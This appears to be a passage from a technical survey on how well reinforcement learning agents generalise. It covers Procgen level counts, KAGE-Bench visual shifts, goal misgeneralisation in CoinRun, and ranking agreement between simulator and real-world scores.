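The values in the first column are probably averages at the end of the sequence, although the printed formula for average performance covers the whole sequence, including the time before the agent trains on a version. Under that formula, an agent that learned four tasks perfectly but scored 0 on each beforehand would average only 0.625. PackNet has 0.87 on a sequence of four tasks with different goals, so it would need about 0.65 on tasks it had not yet begun, even if it mastered each one as soon as training on it started. The fine-tuning figures roughly fit an end-of-sequence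 average. If success was 1 after training on each version and then fell by 0.63 on the first three, the final average would be (3 × 0.37 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.53, close to the 0.59 in the table.

None of these measures is a zero-shot score. By the time COOM measures forgetting in the red rooms, the agent has trained there for 200,000 iterations. An agent could fail completely when it first meets red walls, quickly learn to play there, retain that skill to the end and receive an excellent score. A zero-shot test would record only the initial failure. Which kind of test is more useful depends on whether the agent will be able to train after its surroundings change.

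COOM's procedure could produce zero-shot scores too. After every 1,000 iterations, Tomilin and colleagues test the agent for ten episodes on every version in the sequence, including those it hasn't trained on yet. The last test before the switch from default to red would show how an agent trained only on the default version performs on red, blue and shadows. Later tests would show whether training in red and blue rooms helps the agent with shadows before it trains on that version. The main results table doesn't list these scores separately.

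Such zero-shot scores would be meaningful only for an agent that uses the same output layer throughout. If each version has its own output layer, the layer for the red version still has its random starting weights when the agent first enters a red room, so the agent would fail whatever its encoder had learned. Tomilin and colleagues found that agents with a single output layer tended to do worse at continual learning, so separate layers suit COOM's own measures but not a zero-shot test.

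## How many training levels are enough: CoinRun and Procgen

Lample and Chaplot's Doom agent trained on ten maps. With a level generator, researchers can train an agent on as many levels as they like and measure how many it needs before it copes with new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) ran this experiment in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a platform game they designed for it.

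The player starts at the far left of a CoinRun level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The episode ends when the player touches an obstacle, collects the coin, or 1000 steps pass. Only the coin earns a reward, so an agent's score amounts to the percentage of levels it completes.

### Splitting the levels by seed

Researchers train the agent on a fixed list of level seeds and test it zero-shot on other seeds. Both sets of levels come from the same generator and are equally hard on average, so the generalisation gap reflects only the agent's familiarity with its training levels, unlike the gaps on the Formula 1 circuits and the new Doom maps.

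Cobbe and colleagues used eight training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth condition in which every episode had a new level. All agents trained with PPO for 256 million steps. The researchers repeated everything five times with new training sets and measured each result over 10,000 episodes. They compared two image-processing networks, the three-layer Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, with gaps calculated from the unrounded figures.

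| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
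| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, the Nature and IMPALA networks both complete over 99% of those levels but fail a third of new ones. The IMPALA network needs about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between its scores on training and new levels below 2 percentage points, and the Nature network needs 16,000. The Nature network's gap narrows partly because its training score falls from 99% to 89%, as it can't master so many levels in the same number of steps.

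The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, where the agent must find its way through a maze and can see only the cells around it, the gap between training and test scores was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and fell below 1 point only with 64,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, 6,400 levels nearly closed the gap, with scores of 11.7 in training and 11.4 in the test. But agents trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9 in the test, so a training set large enough to close the gap may still be too small for agents to learn the game well.

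### Network design and regularisation

The IMPALA network's advantage does not come from having many more parameters. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, report about 622,000 and 600,000 parameters for the two networks. IMPALA-Large, a version with more layers and channels, generalised better still, although Cobbe and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond that size.

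They also tried standard remedies for overfitting on a fixed set of 500 levels:

- L2 regularisation penalises large weights.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and worked best at a rate of 10%.
- Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network.
- Data augmentation covers random rectangles of the image with random colours, much like domain randomisation.

All four methods improved test performance, though dropout helped less than L2 regularisation. Combining the three methods other than dropout was only slightly better than using one of them, perhaps because they address the same weakness.

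Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased the reward for varied choices. Both probably make it harder to memorise a sequence of moves, because the agent often ends up slightly off its usual path. The comparison isn't exact, because these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as the agents with L2 regularisation.

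### Procgen and StarPilot

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. (Procgen's CoinRun leaves out two small squares that showed the player's speed in the 2018 version, which makes it significantly harder.) The suite has two standard settings:

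| Setting | Training levels | Training steps | Computing time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 500 | 200 million | about 24 GPU-hours |
| Easy | 200 | 25 million | about 3 GPU-hours |

In both settings, the test uses new levels from the same generator. The researchers chose 500 training levels because generalisation begins to improve at around that number. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels in some games.

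To combine the games into one score, they rescale each return R:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_min is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, so it serves the same purpose as the blind agent's score in the building tests. R_max is the best possible score or an estimate of it.

StarPilot is the suite's side-scrolling shooter. Enemies fire directly at the player, as the monsters do in TakeCover, but here the player can shoot back. Levels can also contain fixed turrets, impassable meteors and clouds that block the view. The level seed determines which enemies and obstacles appear and when. In the hard setting, R_min is 1.5 and R_max is 35, and in the easy setting they are 2.5 and 64. Both maximum values come from PPO agents that played close to optimally after training for 8 billion steps.

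*Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) lists StarPilot among six Procgen games with large generalisation gaps. The original Procgen paper shows its StarPilot results only as curves, but *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives numbers for PPO agents trained on 200 easy levels. The table averages over two network designs.

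| Training steps | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 18.1 | 18.4 | −0.2 |
| 25 million | 30.0 | 27.9 | 2.1 |

Random play on the new levels scored 1.7. The gap between training and new levels was indistinguishable from zero after 8 million steps and small but clear after 25 million, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 2.8. The agents had probably not trained enough to overfit at 8 million steps, although the longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16. Even the longer-trained agents scored 36 points below R_max on new levels, so overfitting explains only a small part of their shortfall.

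Network size also mattered in the hard setting. When Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in the IMPALA network, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16, it learned faster and generalised better. The Nature network almost completely failed to train.

They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which completing one level leads to the next, as in many Atari games. In most of the games, agents became competent on the first several levels. Tests with the levels in a random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

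### How irrelevant details let an agent memorise

Visual overfitting can also help an agent memorise its training levels. Song and colleagues found an example in the platform game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, using 47 training levels and 11 test levels. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. These change steadily as the player advances, so an agent can use them to tell how far it has got and which moves come next. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached the same training reward of 5,000.

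Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test reward rose from 1052 to 1141 with the Nature network and from 1130 to 1250 with the IMPALA network. The standard deviation between training runs was 40. The scoreboard therefore harmed generalisation, but removing it left test rewards far below the training reward of 5,000, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because test episodes start at various points in the levels. Clouds and background textures also stood out in the saliency maps. They move backwards as the player runs forwards, so they too are correlated with progress.

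To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues kept the game itself fixed and changed only what the agent observes:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here s is the true state. The function f produces the useful part of the observation and is the same in every level, while g_θ produces an irrelevant part that depends on the level seed θ. The function h joins the two parts, for instance by placing them side by side. Changing the level is therefore a visual shift in the strict sense.

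A small invented example shows why one level isn't enough. Suppose the right action is always 2s and the useful part of the observation equals s. In the only training level, the irrelevant part equals 4s, so the agent can earn full reward by doubling the useful part, halving the irrelevant part, or using a mixture of these two policies. In a new level the irrelevant part equals −2s, so halving it gives −s, which moves the agent the wrong way. Training on both levels rules out that policy, which is why adding levels helps.

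In simple linear control tasks, Song and colleagues found that the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant values. They also hid the useful part of the observation, so that agents could succeed only by memorising each level. On one such task, the Nature network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-Large couldn't memorise even 2. Their order was reversed in CoinRun tests, which suggests that the better networks generalise partly because they are worse at memorising. The images in these tasks were computed from a few numbers, so the same limits may not apply to games.

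### How much an agent's representation reveals about the level

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, measured this kind of memorisation in Procgen. They trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of each game. Each agent's network both chooses actions and predicts future reward, and they trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from the output of the last layer shared by these two functions. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

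Their main measure is mutual information, which is how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the level. For 200 equally likely levels they estimate it as

I = ln 200 + average of ln p(correct level),

where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct level. If the classifier is always certain and right, I is ln 200, or about 5.3. If it can only guess, I is 0. Across all games and training methods, this measure had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap. It doesn't require any test levels, so researchers could use it as a warning sign during training.

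There is also a theoretical link. If expected returns lie between −D/2 and D/2, and the agent trains on N levels, then

generalisation gap ≤ √(2D² × I / N),

where I is now the information that the policy's actions carry about the level, which can't exceed what the representation contains. In a game worth 10 points, D is 20. With 200 levels, the bound is 4.6 points if the level is fully identifiable and 2 points if I is 1.

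Garcin and colleagues changed how often the agent trained on each of the 200 levels, without adding any:

| Levels the agent trains on most | Classifier accuracy | Effect compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 49% | – |
| Those where its reward predictions are least accurate | 35% | Smaller gap and faster learning |
| Those its representation reveals least about | 19% | Smallest gap, but the lowest test score |

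The second rule, which belongs to the same family as level replay by regret, makes the agent practise less on levels where it predicts the reward accurately. This works against memorisation because an agent can predict the reward on a particular level exactly only if it can tell which level it is in, so these are the levels it is most likely to have memorised. The rule didn't improve test scores in 3 of the 16 games.

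The third rule reduced overfitting most, but training performance also fell sharply. Some information about the level is useful, since a player in a maze has to know where the walls are. High classifier accuracy alone therefore does not prove that an agent has memorised its levels.

DRED, the paper's method, trains a model to imitate the original levels and uses it to generate new ones. This increases N in the bound while keeping the new levels similar to the test levels. In a grid-based navigation task, DRED scored 1.2 times as high as the next best method on held-out levels. Other level generators had gradually come to produce levels unlike the test levels.

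### The moved coin

In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that runs right and an agent that looks for the coin get the same score on every training level and every new level from the generator. The IMPALA network's 98% in the test doesn't show which of the two it learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

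Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 altered levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The 3.6-point difference is too large to be chance with so many levels, but it could come entirely from the trained agent dodging obstacles better. The agent could still play well and picked up coins by accident, whereas the same score in an ordinary test on new seeds would suggest that an agent had memorised its training levels.

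These cases get the same score because dying and finishing without the coin both earn nothing. Testers can tell them apart by counting how often the agent collects the coin, how often it reaches the end without it, and how often it dies or gets stuck. Counting outcomes separately would also help with the fake lane in CarRacing.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, which had always stood beside the coin. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The part of the network that predicts reward gave its highest value just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

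More ordinary levels would not fix this, since 100,000 is already far more than the IMPALA network needed to close the gap. But placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find the coin anywhere when its training positions covered the rightmost 20% of the level.

Armstrong and colleagues raised the success rate to 71.7% with their company's proprietary method, which proposes several possible goals and lets a person choose between them. Their agent trained for another 100,000 steps on altered levels, using its own estimate of the reward, so the result isn't zero-shot.

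### What new seeds leave out

Procgen's test levels also use the same artwork as its training levels, because the seed selects backgrounds and objects for both from one fixed collection. If a game had 100 backgrounds and chose one at random for each level, the chance that a particular background never appeared in 500 training levels would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Nearly every test level would therefore be a new combination of pictures the agent had already seen.

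An agent can score as well on levels generated from new seeds as on its training levels and still fail when the artwork is new. To test for this, researchers would have to keep some of the artwork out of training, as Dosovitskiy and Koltun did with textures in Doom. Splitting levels by seed also makes it hard to tell why an agent fails, because a new seed changes the layout, the objects and the background together.

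### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, often in the easy setting, which takes less compute. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on seeds from 200 upwards. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies the split to learned simulators, training the simulators on a million recorded steps per game from 200 levels and testing the agents on other levels. But not all Procgen results measure generalisation. The main results in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) are scores on the 200 levels the agents trained on.

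Changes to the network have continued to improve test scores. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave agents the last 16 frames instead of one, processed them with filters that span time as well as space, and doubled the number of channels. The mean normalised score on new easy levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64. The new filters and a shorter stack of eight frames didn't help PPO in the same way and sometimes lowered its scores, so the benefit also depends on the learning algorithm.

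In a 2026 study, Keshari questions how researchers measure the gap. A policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample actions with these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, a digging game, the same agents scored 5.9 on new levels when their actions were sampled and 0.6 when they always took the most likely action, while random play scored 1.2. All 11 published code bases that tested on new levels used sampling for this kind of agent, but nine did so without an explicit setting in the test code.

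In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem, agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.9 on training levels and 3.0 on new ones. Random play scored 3.2 on the new levels, so there was no measurable transfer, which the gap of 3.9 between the agents' scores doesn't show on its own. Keshari recommends reporting random play on both sets of levels, along with the rule for choosing actions. This rule may matter less for stronger agents, because most of those in the study were weakly trained, with a mean normalised score of only 0.19 on new levels after 8 million steps.

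## One visual factor at a time: KAGE-Bench

Cherepanov and colleagues built KAGE-Bench to avoid changing several things at once, as Procgen's new seeds and LevDoom's harder levels do. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It is a platform game with 34 pairs of training and test conditions. The two conditions in a pair have the same physics and rewards, and nearly always differ in a single visual setting, such as the background colour.

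The player runs to the right over ground that steps up and down, and has to jump to climb the steps. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the player can move one pixel per step. The agent receives one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, without any earlier frames, and can combine three buttons: left, right and jump. With the default settings, each step earns

reward = 0.2 × (new ground covered, in pixels) − 10 (if jumping) − 0.1 − 5 (if standing still).

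A run without a pause covers about 500 pixels. It earns 100 points for that distance and loses 50 for time and 10 for each jump. The best agents averaged about −9 points, which corresponds to roughly six jumps. An episode counts as a success if the player covers at least 490 pixels.

### Why a visual gap is a gap between two policies

The formal model separates the hidden state s, which includes the positions of the player and the ground, from the image o on the screen. A visual setting v determines the probability O_v(o | s) that state s produces image o. The policy chooses action a with probability π(a | o), which depends only on the image. To find out how the agent behaves in a given hidden state, one averages over the images that the state can produce:

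π_v(a | s) = sum over all images o of π(a | o) × O_v(o | s).

Cherepanov and colleagues call π_v the induced state policy. When the colours change, the same states produce different images, so π_v can change even though the network's weights stay the same.

An invented game with two hidden states shows the calculation. The ground ahead is either flat, where the player should run, or has a step, where the player should jump. In the training graphics, every image shows clearly which it is. The agent jumps 10% of the time on flat ground and 90% of the time at a step. In the test graphics, glare hides the step in three quarters of the images, and the agent treats those images as flat ground. At a step, it now jumps with probability

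0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

If each state comes up half the time and the right action earns one point, the agent averages 0.9 points per decision in training and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 in the test. A player who knows the hidden state but jumps at only 30% of the steps would also average 0.6. The gap of 0.3 is therefore the difference between two policies in the same hidden game, one that jumps at 90% of steps and one at 30%.

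The same argument applies to whole episodes. Both players start from the same distribution of states and choose each action with the same probability in every state. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so any given sequence of states and actions is equally likely for both players. Anything calculated from the states and actions, including the return, the distance and the success rate, has the same average for both.

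The proof assumes that the policy has no memory. AttentionAgent's controller carries information from one step to the next, so the agent can act differently in the same state depending on earlier images. To cover such an agent, the proof would have to include the contents of the agent's memory in the hidden state.

The result means that any drop in score comes from the agent's response to the new images, and the pairing identifies which setting caused it. Neither shows that a better agent could have avoided the drop. In the example, the glare removes information, so no policy that relies on a single image could always jump at the right time. As with the Formula 1 circuits, there are no scores for agents trained directly on the test conditions.

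### Losses in the six groups

Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents for each pair, each with a different seed, using PPO with a small convolutional network. The next table averages over the pairs in each group. The losses are percentages of the training value, so a fall in success from 90% to 42% is a loss of 53.3%.

| Group | Pairs | Success in training | Success in the test | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
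|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 12% |
| Effects (added lights) | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 21% |
| Layout (colour of the platforms) | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30% |
| Distractors (extra figures and shapes) | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4% |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2% |

The layout group changes only the colour of the ground, from cyan to red, and not its shape. The group contains only one pair, so the 62.8% result is for that colour change, and other colours might give a very different figure.

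Of the ten background pairs, five lose more than 90% of their success and the other five lose less than 20%, so the average of 53.3% is not close to the result for any pair. The five pairs with the larger losses all have a black background in training.

| Background in training | Background in the test | Success in training | Success in the test | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 90% | 7% | 92.2% |
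| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 80% | 65% | 18.8% |
| Black | Any of 128 images | 90% | 6% | 93.3% |
| One image | Another image | 94% | 85% | 9.6% |
| Three images | Another image | 77% | 78% | −1.3% |

The second and third rows have the same test colours, so the large difference between them comes from training. Training on three background colours prevented most of the loss. Three grass colours were not enough for Maiorca's CarRacing agents, perhaps because the blue channel never varied. In KAGE-Bench, the red, green and blue training backgrounds vary all three channels, and the test colours are mixtures of the training colours.

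An agent trained on a black background gets zeros from every background pixel, so its network doesn't learn during training how to handle other values there. A single detailed image provides much more variety, because by default it scrolls at half the speed of the ground, and different parts of it pass the same spot on the screen. This may be why an agent trained on one image copes fairly well with another. In CarRacing, the agents that failed on image backgrounds had also trained on nearly uniform scenery.

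The effect of distractors depends heavily on what the agent uses to find the player. Adding figures from 27 designs, fixed in place in the level, had no measurable effect on an agent playing as a skeleton. But success fell by 92.0% when the level included seven moving shapes with the same form and colour as the player. The agent sees a single image and has no memory, so it may not be able to tell which shape it controls.

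Not all the agents learned the game. The nine filter pairs all have "no filters" as the training condition, but the success rate in that condition ranges from 60% for one set of ten agents to 100% for another. The 60% has a standard error of 16 points, which is what six agents that always succeed and four that never do would produce. Agents that never succeed add zero to both the training and test averages, so the percentage losses still describe the agents that learned. But the averages for three different sets of ten agents, 60%, 67% and 100%, show how much results can vary by chance between training runs.

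### How distance can hold up while success collapses

When the test removed all colour from the image, the agents covered 436 pixels on average, 12.6% less than the 499 they covered in training, but their success rate fell from 100% to 2%.

Success requires 490 pixels in 500 time steps, so the player can lose only ten time steps per episode. An agent that jumps too late at a few ledges, losing 15 time steps at each, will cover most of the level but fail nearly every time. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the threshold to represent a nearly complete run and state that they did not tune it to exaggerate the gaps, but it still means that small errors can make a run count as a complete failure.

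In the greyscale test the return fell by 593 points, which gives some idea of the agents' errors. If the 63 missing pixels were all steps spent standing still, they would account for about 330 of those points. The remaining 260 or so would correspond to 26 unnecessary jumps per episode. So the agents seem to have kept running but jumped at the wrong times. On a background of random noise, however, they lost 73% of their distance as well as 98.9% of their success. This failure looks no worse than the loss of colour if success is the only measure.

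The order of the groups also depends on the measure. Filters cause the largest loss of success, but backgrounds cause the largest loss of distance, and filters the third largest.

A policy that ignores the screen and holds down right and jump throughout succeeds in 59% of episodes, more often than the trained agents did under any of the filters or added lights. However, it loses 10 points for each of the 500 jumps, so its return is about −5000, compared with −652 for the trained agents under filters. Its return also implies that it stands still for about ten steps per episode, so it succeeds or fails by a pixel or two. An agent can therefore improve its test success by jumping all the time, without learning to see better, so Cherepanov and colleagues recommend reading success together with return.

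### Methods meant to improve robustness

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proposed RAD, which alters the images an agent trains on without changing the learning algorithm. Cherepanov and colleagues combined RAD with PPO and tested two kinds of alteration on eight of the hardest pairs. One adds randomly coloured rectangles, as Cobbe and colleagues did in CoinRun, and the other crops the image at random and stretches the result back to full size.

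With coloured rectangles, every agent learned to complete the training version, and test success improved on seven of the eight pairs. Most of the losses remained large:

| Change in the test | Loss of success, ordinary PPO | Loss of success, PPO with coloured rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes like the player | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| Four added lights | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Maximum brightness | 95.6% | 84.0% |
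| Hue shifted by 180 degrees | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Red platforms | 62.8% | 96.0% |

The coloured rectangles also helped with both background pairs. When the black background became noise, the average return was −304 with the rectangles, compared with −1979 for ordinary PPO.

Red platforms are the exception, with test success falling from 32% to 4%. This may be because the training rewards an agent for ignoring rectangles in unexpected colours, and a red platform looks a lot like one of those rectangles. If so, the alteration taught the agent that a block's colour doesn't matter, but also that an oddly coloured block isn't ground. Training with recoloured platforms as well as random rectangles would test this explanation.

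Agents trained on cropped and stretched images never learned the game, succeeding only about 1% of the time in training. The same happened with CURL, DrQ and SVEA, three established methods for learning from images. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that moving or stretching the picture destroys information the agent needs. The agent has to judge its distance from a step by where things are on the screen, and some crops remove the player from the picture.

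This explanation is well supported for RAD, because the version that changes only colours learned well with the same algorithm. The evidence is weaker for CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which, unlike PPO, reuse stored experience from earlier policies and ran as separate programs connected to the game through an adapter. Training one of them without any image alterations would show whether the crops and shifts caused the problem.

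### Choosing the pairs and the best score

Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a pilot with the same PPO agent, in which they changed the visual settings one by one. They kept pairs whose losses ranged from mild to severe, so the group averages depend on which pairs they kept and how strong they made each change. Several of the filters are at the end of their range. The brightness filter and hue shift are at their maximum, and the contrast setting pushes almost every colour value to 0 or 255. No common scale exists for comparing the size of these changes with that of turning a teal player pink, so the finding that filters are hardest partly reflects the strengths they chose.

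Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that other changes might be hardest for a different kind of agent. Selecting the pairs with PPO also puts PPO at a disadvantage in later comparisons, because the hard subset consists of pairs on which PPO did badly and was not chosen to expose the weaknesses of other methods.

The scoring rule, by contrast, makes the agents look better. Each agent trains for 25 million steps and is tested after every 300 rounds of PPO. A round has 16,384 steps, so each agent is tested only about five times. KAGE-Bench uses the highest of these results for each measure.

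Suppose an agent always succeeds in the training version, but its success rates in the five tests are 10%, 45%, 20%, 5% and 15%. The results use its best test score, 45%, so its loss is 55%. The finished agent, which scored 15% in the last test, loses 85%. Taking the best score in both versions makes the gap smaller because it raises the test score but can't raise the training score, which is already 100%.

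Luck alone raises the best result a little. Each test consists of 128 episodes. If the true success rate is 50% at every test, one result has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 128), or 4.4 percentage points, and the best of five will average about 55%. Real changes during training have a larger effect, as in the example.

Cherepanov and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that transfer can peak at different times in different runs, which makes any fixed stopping point arbitrary. They want to know whether a method could overcome the gap in principle, and they treat the best score as an upper limit on transfer. The argument is a good one when failures are severe, because if the best of five versions of an agent succeeds in 1% of episodes on a noise background, stopping at another of the five would not have helped.

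It works less well for the small losses. At their best, the agents trained on three images matched their training score on another image, but the finished agents may have done worse. Someone who needs an agent for unfamiliar conditions cannot choose the version that does best there. Choosing by test results also breaks Kirk and colleagues' strict zero-shot rule. A fairer procedure would choose the version by its success on a third background and then test it once on a fourth. Reporting the final score beside the best one would also help, and the learning curves already contain the data.

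The best value of each measure is taken separately, so the training success, test success and distance in one row of the table can also come from different versions of the agent. Calculations that combine them, such as the estimate of unnecessary jumps above, are therefore approximate.

### Earlier tests on simulated robots

Three benchmarks before KAGE-Bench also changed one visual factor at a time. They modify the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged robot walk or swinging a ball into a cup, with scores up to 1000.

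DMControl Remastered comes from Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*. A "visual seed" picks the floor, the background, the robot's colour, the camera position and the lighting, separately from the seed that fixes the robot's starting position. Agents trained on the original graphics lost between 74% and 100% of their score when all five changed together. Grigsby and Qi then switched on one factor at a time. These are the average scores of two SAC agents on the ball-and-cup task:

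| What changed | With random shifts of the training images | With random shifts and colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 935 | 956 |
| Lighting | 919 | 955 |
| Camera | 873 | 890 |
| Robot colour | 261 | 928 |
| Floor | 147 | 949 |
| Background | 119 | 509 |
| Everything | 103 | 322 |

Random colour changes in training almost eliminated the losses from a new floor or a recoloured robot, but removed only about half the loss from a new background. A test that changed everything at once would have shown an improvement from 103 to 322 without showing which visual factors it came from.

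*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which has two kinds of test, random colours and video backgrounds, each in an easy and a hard version. The colour test recolours the background, the floor and the robot together, so it can't separate their effects. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) still uses the benchmark for its main experiments.

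*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers set the strength of each visual change between 0 and 1. For agents trained without distractions, the best methods lost half their score at a strength of 0.6 for colours, 0.2 for the camera and less than 0.1 for a new background blended into the old one. The three scales measure different things, but each shows how quickly performance falls as one change grows. KAGE-Bench's pairs mostly measure performance at only one strength of a change.

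Stone and colleagues found that colour changes did the least harm, whereas in KAGE-Bench the filters, many of which change colours, cause the largest loss of success. Differences in how performance is measured may explain much of the disagreement. Control-suite scores reflect partial performance, as distance does in KAGE-Bench, and when measured by distance, backgrounds also do more harm than filters in KAGE-Bench.

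The effect of cropping also differs between benchmarks. Cropping seems to prevent learning in the platform game, but random crops raised SAC's average from 265 to 836 on the unaltered control tasks, so it can make learning possible elsewhere.

Compared with these suites, KAGE-Bench offers many more visual settings and a game that runs fast enough to test them. The full set of 340 training runs takes about 500 GPU-hours. *RL-ViGen*, a 2023 benchmark, responded to the opposite complaint, that existing tests covered isolated tasks and kinds of change. It combines varied tasks, including driving and robot manipulation, with many types of visual and other changes.

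Testing factors separately can also miss their interactions. Stone and colleagues found that combined distractions reduced performance more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. If new colours leave an agent with 80% of its score and a new camera angle leaves it with 70%, multiplying gives 56% for both together, but the actual score would be lower.

KAGE-Bench contains one small check of this kind, because one of its pairs changes both the player's shape and its colour. Turning the player from a circle into a line lowered success by 30.0%, and turning it from teal to pink lowered it by 14.1%. If these effects multiplied, a pink line would lower success by 40%, but the measured loss was 31.3%. The difference could easily be due to chance, because each pair had ten agents and some of them never learned the game.

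## Do these scores predict robustness in the real world?

The CarRacing and Doom scores in the earlier sections all come from modified simulated games, with no matching scores from a physical machine. To find out whether such scores predict how agents cope in the real world, researchers need to score several agents both on the benchmark and on a physical car or robot. The benchmark predicts well if the two sets of scores agree, or at least put the agents in the same order. The measurements of agreement below come from indoor robots and robot arms.

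### Measuring agreement: an example with five agents

In an invented example, five agents drive a simulated car with altered colours, then a small real car on an indoor track. Each score is the percentage of laps an agent completes.

| Agent | Simulator | Real car | Rank in the simulator | Rank on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 85 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 3 | 2 |
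| D | 75 | 75 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The linear (Pearson) correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. Write x for the simulated scores, which average 70, and y for the real ones, which average 56. Then

r = Σ(x − 70)(y − 56) / √(Σ(x − 70)² × Σ(y − 56)²) = 2750 / √(3250 × 2770) ≈ 0.92,

where 1 would be a perfect rising line and 0 no linear relationship. The rank (Spearman) correlation uses only the order. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents,

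ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 20 / (5 × 24) = 0.

The linear correlation is 0.92 only because of E, which fails everywhere. Without E, it is −1, so anyone who used this simulator to choose among the four competent agents would pick the worst of them.

Rank correlation has a weakness too, because swapping two agents that score 70 and 71 counts as much as swapping two that score 70 and 20. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each agent, it takes the largest difference in real score between that agent and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all agents. In the example, the differences are 15 points for A and D, 10 for B and C, and 0 for E, so the MMRV is 10 points, or 0.10 on the usual scale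 from 0 to 1.

Five agents is also a very small sample. If a simulator ranked them at random, the rank correlation would be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders).

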